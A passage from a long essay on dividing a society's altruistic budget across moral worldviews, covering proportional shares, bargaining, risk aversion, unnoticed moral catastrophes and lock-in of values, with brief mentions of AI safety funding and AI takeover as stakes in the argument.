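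How a society classifies AI risk matters more. Someone who funds AI safety only to protect people alive today shares the values of the Global Health and Wellbeing worldview but reaches the conclusion of the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview. If a society had 20% credence in this position, moving it from one worldview to the other would shift a fifth of the budget. A society can reduce this problem by assigning credences to moral values first, then letting the people responsible for each set of values choose causes based on the evidence. The health team could then fund AI safety or pandemic preparedness if either did more for people alive today than malaria nets.

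A society also has to decide which worldviews to leave out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a person who is almost sure that giving glory to God is worthless but gives slight credence to its being enormously valuable. With proportional shares, she wastes at most a slight share of her money on it, whereas averaging might require her to devote her life to it. Chappell makes the same point in defence of his subagents, since a worldview that should have been left out gets only a small part of the portfolio.

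### Ignoring the stakes

The same limit applies to worldviews that turn out to be right. Assuming constant returns, the society that gives longtermism 10% of its resources achieves 10% of the good it could have done if longtermism is true, 30% if the animal worldview is true, and 60% if the health worldview is true. The society that averages achieves all the good it could have done if longtermism is true, and none otherwise.

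Proportional shares look worse outside charity. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, quotes a proposal that people should follow each moral theory in a proportion of cases equal to their credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat, and who has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. Under the proposal Sempere quotes, she would eat meat at three meals out of five. Nearly everyone would say that she should give it up, because the possible wrong is so much worse than the lost pleasure.

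So stakes ought to affect the allocation, but it is hard to include them without letting them dominate it. Suppose a society multiplied its credence in each worldview by the number of digits in that worldview's claimed value per dollar, which is one for health, three for animals and four for longtermism. The shares would be 32%, 47% and 21%. If longtermists then raised their claim a billionfold, to 4 trillion, their share would rise to 46%. Large claims affect the shares far less than they do under averaging, but a worldview can still gain by claiming more, and the method still needs a common unit of value. Chappell says he isn't sure there is a good way to take account of stakes without bringing swamping back. He concedes that the allocation has "an element of arbitrariness", and calls this a real drawback of his approach.

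Bargaining takes some account of stakes without needing a common unit of value, because it considers how much each theory's advocates care about one decision compared with others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Utilitarians care much more about the donation, while defenders of common sense care much more about the killing. Under the Nash formula, she should toss a coin for each choice if she treats them separately. If she treats them as one, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, so that each theory's advocates get their way on the choice they care about more.

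The outcome of bargaining depends on which decisions people negotiate together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a flaw, because nobody can negotiate every decision at once. For example, longtermists might get a larger share of the aid budget if parliament negotiated it together with laws on other matters, which they may care less about, than if it negotiated the budget alone. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging, though their published paper leaves the question open.

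### Shares that contradict each other over time

Sempere's own objection is to fixed annual budgets. Suppose a society spends $50 million on global health and $50 million on reducing extinction risk every year. In the first year, the last $1 million spent on health saves 200 lives, and the last $1 million spent on extinction risk cuts the chance of extinction by 5 in a billion. In the second year, good health projects are plentiful and good risk projects are scarce, so the last $1 million spent on health saves 400 lives, and the last $1 million spent on risk cuts the chance of extinction by only 2 in a billion.

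By keeping its budgets fixed, the society behaves as though a 1-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk were worth 40 lives in the first year and 200 in the second. If it had moved $1 million from health to risk in the first year and the same amount back in the second, it would have saved about 200 more lives and cut the chance of extinction by a further 3 in a billion. Everyone involved in the decision would prefer this, whatever their worldview. The objection is powerful because it doesn't depend on how many lives a cut in extinction risk is worth.

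Sempere thinks more elaborate schemes could fix the problem by letting worldviews trade, but he calls them hacks because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things, such as which side bargains harder. He suspects a funder would do better to ask how much it values different outcomes, estimate the value of its projects, and move money until the last dollar does equal good in every cause and year. He admits this isn't currently possible, since estimates are fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative longtermism. He thinks better estimates would cost under $10 million, which is small for a foundation with tens of billions.

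A passage he quotes against the foundation contains a partial reply. The foundation planned to give each worldview its own pot of money, with its own standard for deciding whether to spend now or save. A health team with such a pot could hold back $1 million in the first year and use it to save 400 lives in the second, instead of 200 in the first. The risk team needs extra money in the first year and could borrow it from the health team. Each worldview's share would then be fixed over many years but could vary in any single year.

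Loans between moral outlooks may not be repaid. Longtermists who expect a decisive decade for AI would want to borrow heavily now and repay later, but when repayment came due, they might see another threat as more urgent. A single foundation can enforce repayment between its own teams, but a society of many separate donors usually can't.

A more fundamental objection is that Sempere assumes stable relative values exist. Someone who can't say how many hens equal a person may not have such a number. But she still has no reason to turn down an exchange that is better for both hens and people, so the objection justifies having no exchange rate but not passing up those gains.

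### One mind in doubt and many minds that disagree

All of these schemes borrow ideas from politics and markets to help one undecided person. A society consists of people who have mostly made up their minds and disagree with each other. The two problems can need different treatment even when the person's credences match the society's average.

Suppose two societies have constant returns in every cause, and every citizen has the same amount to give. In the first, every citizen has the credences in the table, including 10% in longtermism. In the second, 60% of citizens are certain of the global health worldview, 30% of the animal worldview and 10% of longtermism. If everyone follows the averaging rule, the first society gives everything to the long-term future and the second gives it a tenth. If they use proportional shares instead, both societies give it a tenth.

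The case for proportional shares is stronger in the second society. A theory such as utilitarianism has no interests and so can't be wronged, but citizens who pay taxes and care about global health have a complaint if a tenth of the population takes the whole budget on the grounds that its cause matters 4,000 times as much. Any group could make such a claim, and a rule that rewarded large claims would encourage exaggeration. Karnofsky's agreement between people who don't know who will be rich also makes more sense when the parties are real. So does a disagreement point, because citizens who can't agree on a common fund can still spend their own money on their own causes.

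On the other hand, popularity is poor evidence of truth. The proportion of citizens who believe in longtermism reflects their schooling, their friends and how recently they heard of it, as well as the strength of the arguments. A society that divided its money by the number of people who held each view would have given almost nothing to any moral cause that few people had heard of yet. An individual who is unsure which view is right can give a new idea the credence its arguments deserve, even if nobody else believes it.

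Headcounts also leave out those who can't take part. Hens and future generations have no votes or money, so in a bargain between citizens they get only what citizens who care about them are willing to demand. A person deciding alone can instead assign a subagent to act for them directly.

Donors' wealth determines how private giving is divided, rather than how many people hold a moral outlook or how likely it is thought to be right. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, the worldviews of seven people could have more influence on it than those of millions of ordinary donors. A society that wants its giving to reflect what its members believe has to correct for this, either through public spending or by persuading its richest donors to fund causes they wouldn't have chosen.

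## Does dislike of risk favour spreading resources?

Even a society that had settled on one moral outlook might want to spread its money because it dislikes risk. Defenders of mixed giving often borrow the standard investment advice to diversify, but this can mean three different things. It can mean backing many long shots so that at least one is likely to succeed. It can mean hedging, which is choosing projects so that the good done by one makes up for the harm another might do. It can also mean trying to protect the world from its worst possible futures, which may require putting more money into a single cause.

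### Making sure of doing some good

Suppose a donor can fund either ten unrelated $1 million projects, each with a 10% chance of saving 100 lives, or one $10 million project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Either choice saves 100 lives in expectation. But if she funds the ten projects, she has a 65% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

In *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends spreading donations over speculative causes such as shrimp welfare and longtermism. If three surprising moral ideas each have a 30% chance of being right, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one is. He thinks an ideal giver would go by expected good alone, but he finds it hard to stay motivated when he may be wasting his money, and suspects he would choose worse if he had to pick one charity. Staying motivated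 is a good reason to spread donations for someone who might otherwise give less, but it has little bearing on how a society should divide its budget.

Spreading money raises the chance of success only when extra money makes a success bigger without making it likelier. In work to prevent extinction, the benefit of success is fixed and extra money makes success more likely. If $5,000 for AI safety has a 1-in-200-million chance of averting a catastrophe, splitting it among ten AI safety groups gives each gift a 1-in-2-billion chance, so the total is still 1 in 200 million. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something has to give some of her money to a cause such as malaria nets.

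Investors have a better reason to spread. Someone with $100,000 of savings might buy shares in start-ups that each have an independent 10% chance of returning twenty times her money and a 90% chance of failing. On average she doubles her money however many she backs, but her chance of losing everything is 90% if she backs one and about 1 in 38,000 if she backs a hundred. That risk matters to her because the first $100,000 pays for food and a home, and the next $100,000 pays for things she needs less. The value of saving a life doesn't fall in this way as more lives are saved, so this reason for spreading doesn't apply to spending that aims to save lives.

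In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) distinguishes choices people make for themselves from choices they make for others. He argues that donors choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should maximise expected welfare, although there may be other reasons to split a donation in realistic cases.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

Many donors still prefer the safer project. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Evie, who has $1,000 and believes that preventing extinction does the most expected good. A gift to that cause would almost certainly change nothing, so she is tempted to give to global health instead. This would protect her from wasting her money, but it would do nothing about extinction risk. They argue that being risk-averse about the difference one makes can conflict with wanting the world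 to go well.

They show this with a coin toss. The figures below are the total amount of good in the world.

| Donor's choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Safe gift, which adds 10 either way | 20 | 10 |
| Risky gift, which adds 0 on heads and 21 on tails | 10 | 21 |

The safe gift leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and the risky gift with an even chance of 10 or 21. The risky gift is plainly better for the world, but a donor who hates the thought of achieving nothing may choose the safe one. If the value she placed on her own contribution grew with its square root, she would prefer the safe gift until the risky one added 40 on tails. (Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 22.5, which seems to be a slip.)

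The losses add up when several people choose this way. Rio and Renzo can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one pays off. If both men choose the certain option, they save four lives and cause two small harms, whereas if both gamble, they save four lives and cause no harm.

With enough donors, the gambles don't need to be linked, as in Wilkinson's defence of independent long shots. If 10,000 people can each save one life for certain or take an independent 10% chance of saving eleven, they save 10,000 lives by all playing safe. If they all gamble, each will probably save no one, but together they save about 11,000 lives on average, with only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving fewer than 10,000.

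Greaves and colleagues suspect that many cautious donors want their own lives to have meaning. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one whose gift to prevent extinction changed nothing may feel that the sacrifice was pointless. They doubt this is coherent for someone who seeks meaning through benevolence, since real benevolence would aim at the better world. The motive is understandable in a person, but a government can have a version of it too if its ministers want successes to show voters. The coin example involves only one chooser, so it applies to governments as well.

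The wish to avoid personal failure may also favour doing nothing. *Better difference-making views*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that almost any project could backfire. A donor who judges her action by the difference it makes counts the risk of it setting off a tornado as a reason not to act, even if doing nothing was equally likely to lead to a different tornado.

### Hedging against harm

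An investor who buys shares can lose only what she paid, but a charitable project can make things worse. Saving people's lives may increase the amount of meat eaten, for example, which is bad for farm animals, and nobody knows what the effects on wild animals would be. Suppose a society refuses to measure effects on people, farm animals and wild animals on one scale, and thinks the expected effect of each $1 million lies in these ranges.

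| Spending | Effect on people | Effect on farm animals | Effect on wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| $1 million on farm animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| $1 million on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| $1 million, $4 million and $5 million respectively | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

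Each project might harm at least one group, but the mixture in the last row benefits all three in expectation, even at the bottom of every range. For farm animals, the worst case is a loss of 300 from the health spending, a gain of 400 from the farm animal spending and a loss of 50 from the wild animal spending, which leaves a gain of 50. The mixture gives global health only a tenth of the money, so hedging can lead to very unequal shares.

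The example depends on society refusing to compare good across the three groups. If a unit of good is the same size in every column, the worst cases for each $1 million add up to −250 for global health, −10 for farm animals and 80 for wild animals. Spending the whole $10 million on wild animals then does at least 800 units of good, while the mixture guarantees only 110. If the worst cases of a mixture add up to more than zero, at least one project in it must have a positive total worst case, so a society willing to add across groups could be confident of doing good by funding that project alone.

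Long-term work may need hedges too. If safety research helps companies release powerful AI sooner, a society could also fund regulation that slows them down. No single donor has to pay for both, as long as society as a whole funds enough of each.

### Protecting the world from its worst futures

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which people can reasonably dislike risk even when each additional unit of a good is worth as much to them as the last. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve guarantees her 49 new species, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to take the 49.

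On Buchak's theory, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus each successive improvement multiplied by a weight. For a risk-neutral person the weight is p, the probability of doing at least that well, and for a risk-averse person it is smaller, such as p^1.5. With a weight of p^1.5, Sheila's gamble is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35 species, so she should take any guarantee above that.

Now apply the same weight to a world with a 10% chance of disaster (−100), a 10% chance of triumph (+100) and an 80% chance of ending up at 0. Three projects each add one unit of expected value. A steady project, such as malaria nets, adds 1 whatever happens. An insurance project cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and a lottery-ticket project raises the chance of triumph by one point. A risk-averse person values the insurance project at 1.43, the steady project at 1 and the lottery-ticket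 project at 0.49. Someone who is cautious about how the world turns out should therefore fund the insurance project before nets, unlike someone who is cautious about how much difference she herself makes.

For someone who counts only people now alive, preventing extinction is clearly insurance. For a longtermist, it depends on how good or bad the future would be if humanity survived. In Pettigrew's model, humanity has a 1% chance of dying out within a century, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a billion very happy years, and a 1-in-10-million chance of a billion years of misery as bad as the happy ones are good. Most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre futures that matter little. Preventing extinction makes both extremes slightly likelier. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value strongly favours prevention. But under a risk-averse weighting that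 replaces the probability p of an outcome at least as good as a given one with p^1.5, the extra misery counts about three times as much as the extra happiness.

A moderately cautious longtermist should then regard humanity's survival as a bad bet, and the theory seems to favour an early, painless end to humanity. Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice, and says he doesn't know what to conclude.

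He found that the result holds whatever the current probability of extinction, but is much more sensitive to the chance of the happy future. The table below keeps his weight and his hundred-to-one ratio between the happy and miserable futures, and ignores the mediocre ones. The last column starts from a society that would give 15% of its altruistic budget to existential risk if it were neutral about risk, as in the earlier case where the next dollar spent on existential risk does 100 times as much good as one given to the poorest.

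| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | Value of preventing extinction, compared with a risk-neutral view | Share of budget, instead of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 1.4 times | 21% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.06 times | 16% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.46 times | 7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.14 times | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about zero | about zero |
| 1 in 100,000 (Pettigrew) | 1 in 10 million | negative | none |

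Pettigrew's conclusion follows only if a splendid future is very unlikely. If such a future is likely provided humanity survives, the same caution supports spending somewhat more on reducing extinction risk. Between these two cases, caution makes long-term work less attractive but not harmful.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person should not try to avoid a miserable future by hastening extinction. It is better to work directly against the possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism, because any given cut in the chance of misery does more good if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They add that realistic attempts to end humanity would involve violence and could make long-lasting misery more likely. This reply is convincing, and it gives a cautious society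 a reason to move some long-term money from preventing extinction to improving the future if humanity survives. In Pettigrew's own tests, a fund that also improved the odds of good futures came out ahead at this level of caution, though somewhat more cautious people needed a much larger improvement.

### Whose caution should count?

Pettigrew thinks the problem also affects people who don't mind risk. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious. Most people dislike risk, so anyone choosing for humanity should be cautious too.

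Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. They also doubt that anyone can apply the rule to future people, whose attitudes depend on what we do. Suppose a couple's child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the family lives. The child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and bold in a hectic city centre, but would have a slightly worse life in the city. If the parents judge each option by the attitudes of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, because the bold child would mind the gamble less.

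But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow a possible exception for elected representatives and legal proxies. Unlike a private donor, a government spending taxes may therefore have a reason to respect its citizens' caution. This reason covers the citizens it represents now, not the far larger populations in the table above.

### When nobody knows the odds

People also dislike gambles with unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. Funding malaria nets is like betting on the first urn, because trials have measured how well the nets work, while funding work to prevent extinction is like betting on the second.

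Greaves and colleagues show that avoiding unknown odds can lead a group to save fewer lives. Suppose one ball is drawn from each of two urns, one with a known mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from hers is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and, say, 11 with the unknown one. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 10 lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one. A society can likewise make sure it backs the right theory of a disease by funding two rival theories when one of them must be right. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about the world's future, rather than about her own contribution, also has no particular reason to avoid work on preventing extinction, because the chance of extinction is already very uncertain.

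Rethink Priorities, in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), modelled how attitudes to risk change the ranking of causes. When the benefits of preventing a catastrophe were assumed to last 10,000 to 100,000 years, work on existential risk did between five and about a hundred times as much good per dollar as the next-best options, both for risk-neutral people and for people who most want to avoid the worst outcomes. But for people even slightly averse to their own money failing or doing harm, the riskier existential risk projects were worse than doing nothing. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving 10 for certain. Someone who would need at least a 3% chance to give up the certain option would fund none of the existential risk projects. Campaigns against keeping hens in cages did well under almost every attitude, and did more than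 ten times as much good as malaria nets on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer.

A society therefore has most reason to care about the third kind of risk, that the world as a whole will go badly. Its many independent projects already make it nearly certain to do some good, and it needs to hedge mainly where it can't compare the groups it might harm. Caution about how the world goes favours insurance against terrible futures over long shots at very good ones, but it doesn't favour an even spread. A cautious society still needs diminishing returns or moral disagreement to justify dividing its money widely.

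## Which moral disasters might a concentrated society neglect?

A society that put nearly all its altruistic money into preventing extinction could still be committing or ignoring some other moral disaster without knowing it. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, thinks that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably already committing or ignoring such a disaster unknowingly.

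Williams calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale and much of society shares responsibility for it. His rough yardstick for scale is a million victims a year. American slavery meets all three conditions. Responsibility for it extended beyond the owners to people who bought what slaves produced or did too little to stop slavery.

### Two arguments for an unnoticed wrong

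Williams's first argument comes from history. Many crusaders, inquisitors and colonisers believed they were doing good. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, which his parents did not.

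The second argument is that a society could go wrong in many ways. It could be mistaken about who matters morally, how harshly to punish criminals, or what it owes the distant poor or future generations. Suppose there are fifteen such questions, and a society is 95% sure on each one that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance that it avoids catastrophic error on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so it is more likely than not to be committing at least one moral catastrophe.

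Many of these errors come in opposite pairs. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has for decades allowed the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If it doesn't, American culture may be wrongly pressing a similar number of women each year to give up their plans and raise children they did not intend to have.

### Do the arguments hold up?

Williams says that he isn't a historian and that his account of the past is largely an impression. D-PLACE's *Slavery*, a page in an online database of cultures, provides one check, using the *Ethnographic Atlas* compiled by George Murdock and colleagues. Of 1,120 societies with an entry, 535 never practised slavery, 303 had practised it in the past and 282 still did when observers described them. So 52% had slavery at some time, a slim majority. Williams's list of wrongs also includes torture, needless wars and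 oppression of women and minorities, and nearly every society may have committed at least one of them. But the *Atlas* counts a tiny community and an empire as one society each, and a tiny community can't wrong a million people a year. The historical record supports the claim that most societies have had moral blind spots better than the claim that most have committed catastrophes on Williams's scale.

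A critic could also say that the present is unlike the past. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post, cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war shows people converging on better values. But the post also argues that a society that is still improving probably has more to improve. This seems right, though progress probably means that fewer catastrophes remain.

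The figure of 46% depends on invented inputs. If the society is 99% sure of each answer, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54% to 14%. The figure also assumes that the errors are independent. At 95% confidence in each answer, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the fifteen errors share one underlying mistake and can only occur together, and 75% if no two can occur together. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than fifteen and would contain many mutually exclusive pairs. He accepts that someone who denies that there are moral facts can reject the argument.

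His arguments therefore make an unnoticed catastrophe a serious possibility, though they don't establish how likely it is or what it is. That possibility still matters to a society planning its budget.

### Spending money on finding the mistake

Williams sees three problems with spending a little to guard against every possible catastrophe. First, guarding against one error can lead a society into the opposite error, such as fighting too few foreign wars to avoid fighting too many. Second, money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another. Third, a society can't guard against an error nobody has thought of.

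He recommends two general investments instead. Society should learn faster, which requires research in ethics and science and better ways for sound ideas to reach the public. Society should also become easier to change, by saving money to pay for reform and by writing laws that expire unless people renew them. He cites the Corwin Amendment as a warning. Congress passed it in 1861 to keep the slave states in the Union. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and nobody could have amended that rule.

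Williams thinks these investments deserve sacrifices on the scale of a war. He would consider more austere lifestyles, less privacy, and a medical system that concentrates on keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives of the old. This is close to the austere longtermist society that Greaves and Tarsney imagined. He admits that such measures might themselves need reversing.

*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a blog post about Williams's paper, takes this point further by arguing that if moral uncertainty is as widespread as he says, his own remedies are risky too. An open market in moral ideas could spread bad ones, and a society that changes easily could follow a revolutionary into disaster, which is one reason people write values into constitutions. If he replies that some moral knowledge is secure, then people should hold on to it and his programme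 of reform should be more cautious. The objection weakens his case for drastic measures, but ordinary research, such as studying what animals feel, is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

Research that might reveal an unknown moral catastrophe, such as moral philosophy and the study of animal minds, is cheap. One per cent of American charity and foreign aid would be $7.9 billion a year, a huge sum for those fields. The possibility of an unknown catastrophe is therefore a good reason not to spend the whole budget on preventing extinction, but only a weak reason not to spend 95% of it that way. Larger shares for other causes have to be justified by disasters that people already know about.

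### Disasters already in view

In 2024, 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday, 2.3 million of them newborns, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). GiveWell counts 4.33 million of these deaths in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and calculates that child deaths in developing countries would fall by 87.5% if children there died at the same rate as in rich ones. Applying that reduction to the 4.33 million gives about 3.8 million avoidable deaths a year.

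The long-run trend has been very good. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, report that more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950 and one in 27 in 2024. Yet a boy born in Chad is still 39 times likelier to die in those years than one born in Norway. The decline has slowed since 2015 and may have stopped. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths would rise in 2025, to 4.8 million, for the first time in a generation. (It must be starting from a lower estimate for 2024 than UNICEF's.)

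Farm animals are a larger problem by number, but their moral importance is more disputed. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. Williams points out that if a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people. Worldwide, farmers slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. If each counted for a thousandth of a person, that would equal 80 million human deaths, about sixteen times the number of children who die each year. If each counted for a millionth, it would equal 80,000. Counting deaths also leaves out the conditions many of these animals live in, which may be the worst part.

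Wild animals are a still harder case. Insects are so numerous that they would outweigh humanity even if each counted for a billionth as much as a person, but it isn't clear that they feel anything, that their lives are bad, or that anyone is responsible for how they live. Hardly anybody knows how to help them, and almost nothing would change if society stopped spending money on wild insects.

The loss from neglecting a disaster depends on how much good a society's present spending on it does, so the size of the disaster is a poor guide to that loss.

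### What a year of concentration would leave undone

The largest measurable loss would come from ending foreign aid. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, estimated that American aid saved about 3.3 million lives a year (range 2.3 million to 5.6 million). The center's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) puts the number of lives lost to the fall in American spending at between 500,000 and 1 million. On those figures, the remaining American aid still saves roughly 2.5 million lives a year, and other countries now provide most of the world's aid.

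Other estimates are higher. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects 22.6 million extra deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 16.3 million to 29.3 million), or about four million a year, if donors cut aid severely. It projects 9.4 million if present trends continue, the scenario that ISGlobal, the institute behind the study, considers closest to the current path. A separate analysis publicised by UCLA estimates that the American aid agency USAID alone saved 91 million lives over two decades, or about 4.5 million a year.

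The *Lancet Global Health* estimates are based on a correlation. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports that, across 93 countries, higher aid was associated with 39% lower mortality among children under five. Countries that receive more aid may differ in other ways, and recipient governments would replace some of the money if aid ended. Allowing for both, a reasonable guess is that ending all foreign aid would cause two to five million more deaths a year.

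The other losses would be smaller or harder to count. GiveWell's $418 million of grants in 2025 would have saved about 100,000 lives if every dollar had been as effective as a dollar spent on malaria nets. By Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, each $1 million withdrawn from campaigns against cages would leave 200 million more hens caged, though that rate has probably fallen since. American donors would also stop paying for hospices, food banks, shelters and university scholarships.

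Suppose the society moves money into AI safety, starting with American charity and ending with foreign aid, and that Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and the logarithmic curve both hold. The final $174 billion, which comes from foreign aid, then removes only another 0.25% of the risk. If the risk is 10%, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 4,000 and saves an expected two million of the people now alive, which is at the bottom of the range for what the aid would have saved. If the risk is 0.1%, the money saves an expected 20,000 or so.

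Only the value of future lives could justify the last transfer, and on longtermist assumptions it easily does. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the same $174 billion would save an expected 25 billion lives at the higher risk and 250 million at the lower one. A society that ended its aid on this basis would accept millions of deaths a year among identifiable people because of a population estimate, a risk estimate and a curve, none of which anyone can check.

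### Neglect in the other direction

Society's current spending looks no safer, since so little of it goes to reducing existential risk or improving animal welfare. Chappell notes that deference to common sense allowed slavery, the persecution of gay people and factory farming, and thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our generation's common sense were the first to be morally perfect. He therefore argues that dismissing the far future, or shrimp, is a disaster in expectation unless we are overwhelmingly confident that they don't matter.

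Dismissing the slaughter of pigs takes a lot of confidence. Someone who is 95% sure that pigs don't matter, but gives a 5% chance to Williams's assumption that they matter a hundredth as much as people, should regard American pig slaughter as equivalent to 50,000 human deaths a year. To get the figure down to 1,000, she has to be 99.9% sure. Few people who eat pork have looked into the question carefully enough to be that sure.

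Chappell concludes that, contrary to what most people suppose, the burden of proof is on those who would give unfamiliar causes no money, because refusing requires a very definite view and funding requires only a moderate, agnostic one. His argument against giving these causes nothing is convincing. It is less helpful for deciding how much to give, because he uses the size of the stakes to show that a cause deserves a share but sets the share by credibility alone.

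His charge also applies less well to a longtermist than to an ordinary voter, who may dismiss hens by never thinking about them. A longtermist who takes hens and dying children seriously, but believes the next dollar would do more good if spent on preventing extinction, has not ignored them, even if her comparison is wrong.

Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* replies to the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who denies that a culture can make its members unable to know that a practice is wrong. She thinks people in the past who seemed blind to a wrong may simply have chosen not to look. If she is right, more research of the kind Williams wants will not be enough, since people will avoid the results. Chappell has noticed something similar in his students, who reason worst about meat and charity because they feel they must defend what they already do. He suggests letting people admit that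 something is wrong before they are ready to act on it, and put it on a "moral to-do list". A society could do the same, though the list would be a poor substitute for action if the same items stayed on it for decades.

### Could a surviving society correct its mistakes?

Longtermists have a strong reply. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, including every child, and end any chance of righting other wrongs. If humanity survives, it can still abolish factory farming in 2100, and poverty sooner. Even neglect that killed four million people a year for a century would cause 400 million deaths, which on the smallest estimate of future population is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by 4 in a million. Williams gives the reply some support. He argues that a society afraid of doing wrong should not shrink its impact on the world, or let itself die out, because it would then never meet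 its duties to make things better.

Later correction does nothing for people who have already died. Survival also lets wrongs continue, even as it preserves the chance to end them. For example, a civilisation that took factory farming to other planets would multiply it. The reply works only if later generations will be both able and willing to fix the wrongs this one leaves them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that nobody should count on that. It criticises Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable forever.

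The article splits the effect of such a choice into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future when humanity does avoid it, then the gain from an action is

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

Suppose a good future is worth 100, and a world government would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100% but reduce the value of the surviving world to 95. The better odds of survival add (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the worse future subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5. The net loss is 4, yet the government is the better choice under Maxipok. It would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

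*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a 5% loss could last, though a longtermist might answer that bad institutions eventually fall. It judges that civilisation is at least as likely to lock in some arrangement this century as to go extinct. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. Groups that settle space might be able to hold their territory against much stronger attackers, so the values they arrived with would stay. A dictator who at first could hold power for only ten years might use them to secure twenty more, and by then have AI capable of making his rule permanent.

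If this is wrong and the effects of everything except extinction do fade in time, that is awkward for longtermists, many of whom now put AI alignment at the top of their list. An AI takeover might replace humanity without ending the civilisation that humans started, and someone who cared only about that civilisation's survival would then have little reason to give alignment top priority.

A more hopeful argument is that people will become better as they become richer. Once someone has all the comforts she wants, further wealth is worth more to her for moral purposes than for private ones, so even a weak wish to do good could lead a very rich society to spend most of its resources on moral goals. The article's reply is that rich people's moral goals may be mistaken, and they might build endless temples to a favourite god. Their private wants may also be limitless, such as wanting to be richer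 than everybody else. A ruler could also sustain the chosen ignorance Moody-Adams describes by arranging never to hear moral arguments that he suspected would change his mind.

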